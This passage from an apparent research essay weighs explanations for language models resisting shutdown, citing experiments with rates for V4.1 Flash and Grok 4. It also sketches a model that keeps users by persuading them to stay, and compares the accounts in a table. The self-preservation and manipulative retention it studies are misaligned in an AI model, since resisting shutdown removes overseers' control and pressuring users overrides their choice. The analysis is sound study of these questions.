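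If we replace "working" with "running", the same mistake would produce an agent that values staying on. The proof shows that when people compare single steps by their long-term value, and there is enough data, the learned reward equals that value, apart from a constant. The argument is theoretical, though, and the paper doesn't include a test of it on shutdown.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. We would expect this if the feedback rewarded staying on as a means to other goals. According to Chin, Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. Concern for the task alone doesn't explain this, because a maths problem is left unfinished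 whether the shutdown lasts an hour or forever. Imitation might explain it, because characters in stories fear permanent endings.

However, in the Google team's control experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini accepted shutdown every time once they had finished their work. If staying on had become a goal in itself for these models, it was too weak to show up in 2,000 runs. The team didn't test Grok 4 or the DeepSeek models.

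### Lasting because people keep you

A language model can also persist without doing anything to cause this. Companies keep the models that customers use and retire the others. Fangcun noted that in the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens that week. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and change them, so copies could remain after the company loses interest in it. Other developers may imitate whatever made a popular model successful.

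After a few years of this, the models still in use will have traits that make people keep using them, such as being cheap and helpful. Someone who studied only those models might conclude that they had been trying to last, which is the mistake we saw with the unbroken springs. Obvious resistance to shutdown would probably count against a model, since few customers want software they can't turn off.

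Selection could still favour subtler behaviour. Suppose two equally useful models start with the same number of users, and 10% of each model's users consider leaving each year. The first model lets them go, while the second persuades half of them to stay by mentioning the working relationship they would lose, as the models trained on self-preserving answers did. After ten years, the first has kept 35% of its users and the second 60%. The habit of making that argument is enough to produce this difference, even if the second model doesn't care whether it survives.

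This complicates Heylighen's contrast between organisms and machines. Natural selection gave animals internal proxies for survival, such as a dislike of bitter berries, and selection by customers could in time do something similar to models. Human Progress, summarising Boudry, claims that properly designed AI systems needn't develop ambitions to survive because people control their goals from outside. People do control which models they keep, but they may not notice which traits they are selecting for.

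### A principle that fits every explanation

We can describe all these results exactly in terms of free energy, but we could do the same for any other rates. In the earlier two-option case with $\gamma = 1$, an active inference agent blocks a shutdown with exactly the probability that its preferences assign to staying on. We can therefore match V4.1 Flash by setting that preferred probability to 0.39 after a bare warning and 0.02 after an explicit instruction, and match Grok 4 under the stricter wording by setting it to 0.97.

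We can also match the figures without assuming any preference for staying on. Suppose V4.1 Flash always acts on its interpretation of the user's priority. If it interprets the task as the priority in 39% of runs after a bare warning and in 2% after an explicit instruction, it will produce the observed rates. Each of the other explanations can be fitted to the figures in a similar way.

| Explanation | Evidence that favours it | What the agent "prefers" in a free-energy description |
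|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Full compliance once the work was done | Submitted answers |
| Ambiguous instructions | Clear priorities reduced the rate to zero in three models | Whatever the user wants most |
| Imitation of human writing | Training on text alone raised or lowered the behaviour | A typical continuation of the story |
| A means turned into an end | More resistance to a permanent shutdown | Running |
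| Selection by users | None measured so far | Whatever is typical of models that people keep |

The results in the middle column distinguish the explanations, and researchers got them by changing the instructions, the timing or the training text. The free-energy principle didn't predict any of these results. It would have been just as compatible with models that resisted shutdown more after finishing their work.

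Surprisal does play a causal part in one of these explanations, imitation. If that explanation is right, a model avoids shutdown partly because developers trained it to lower the surprisal of human text, and people write as though they want to live. Natural selection would then be the original source of the drive.
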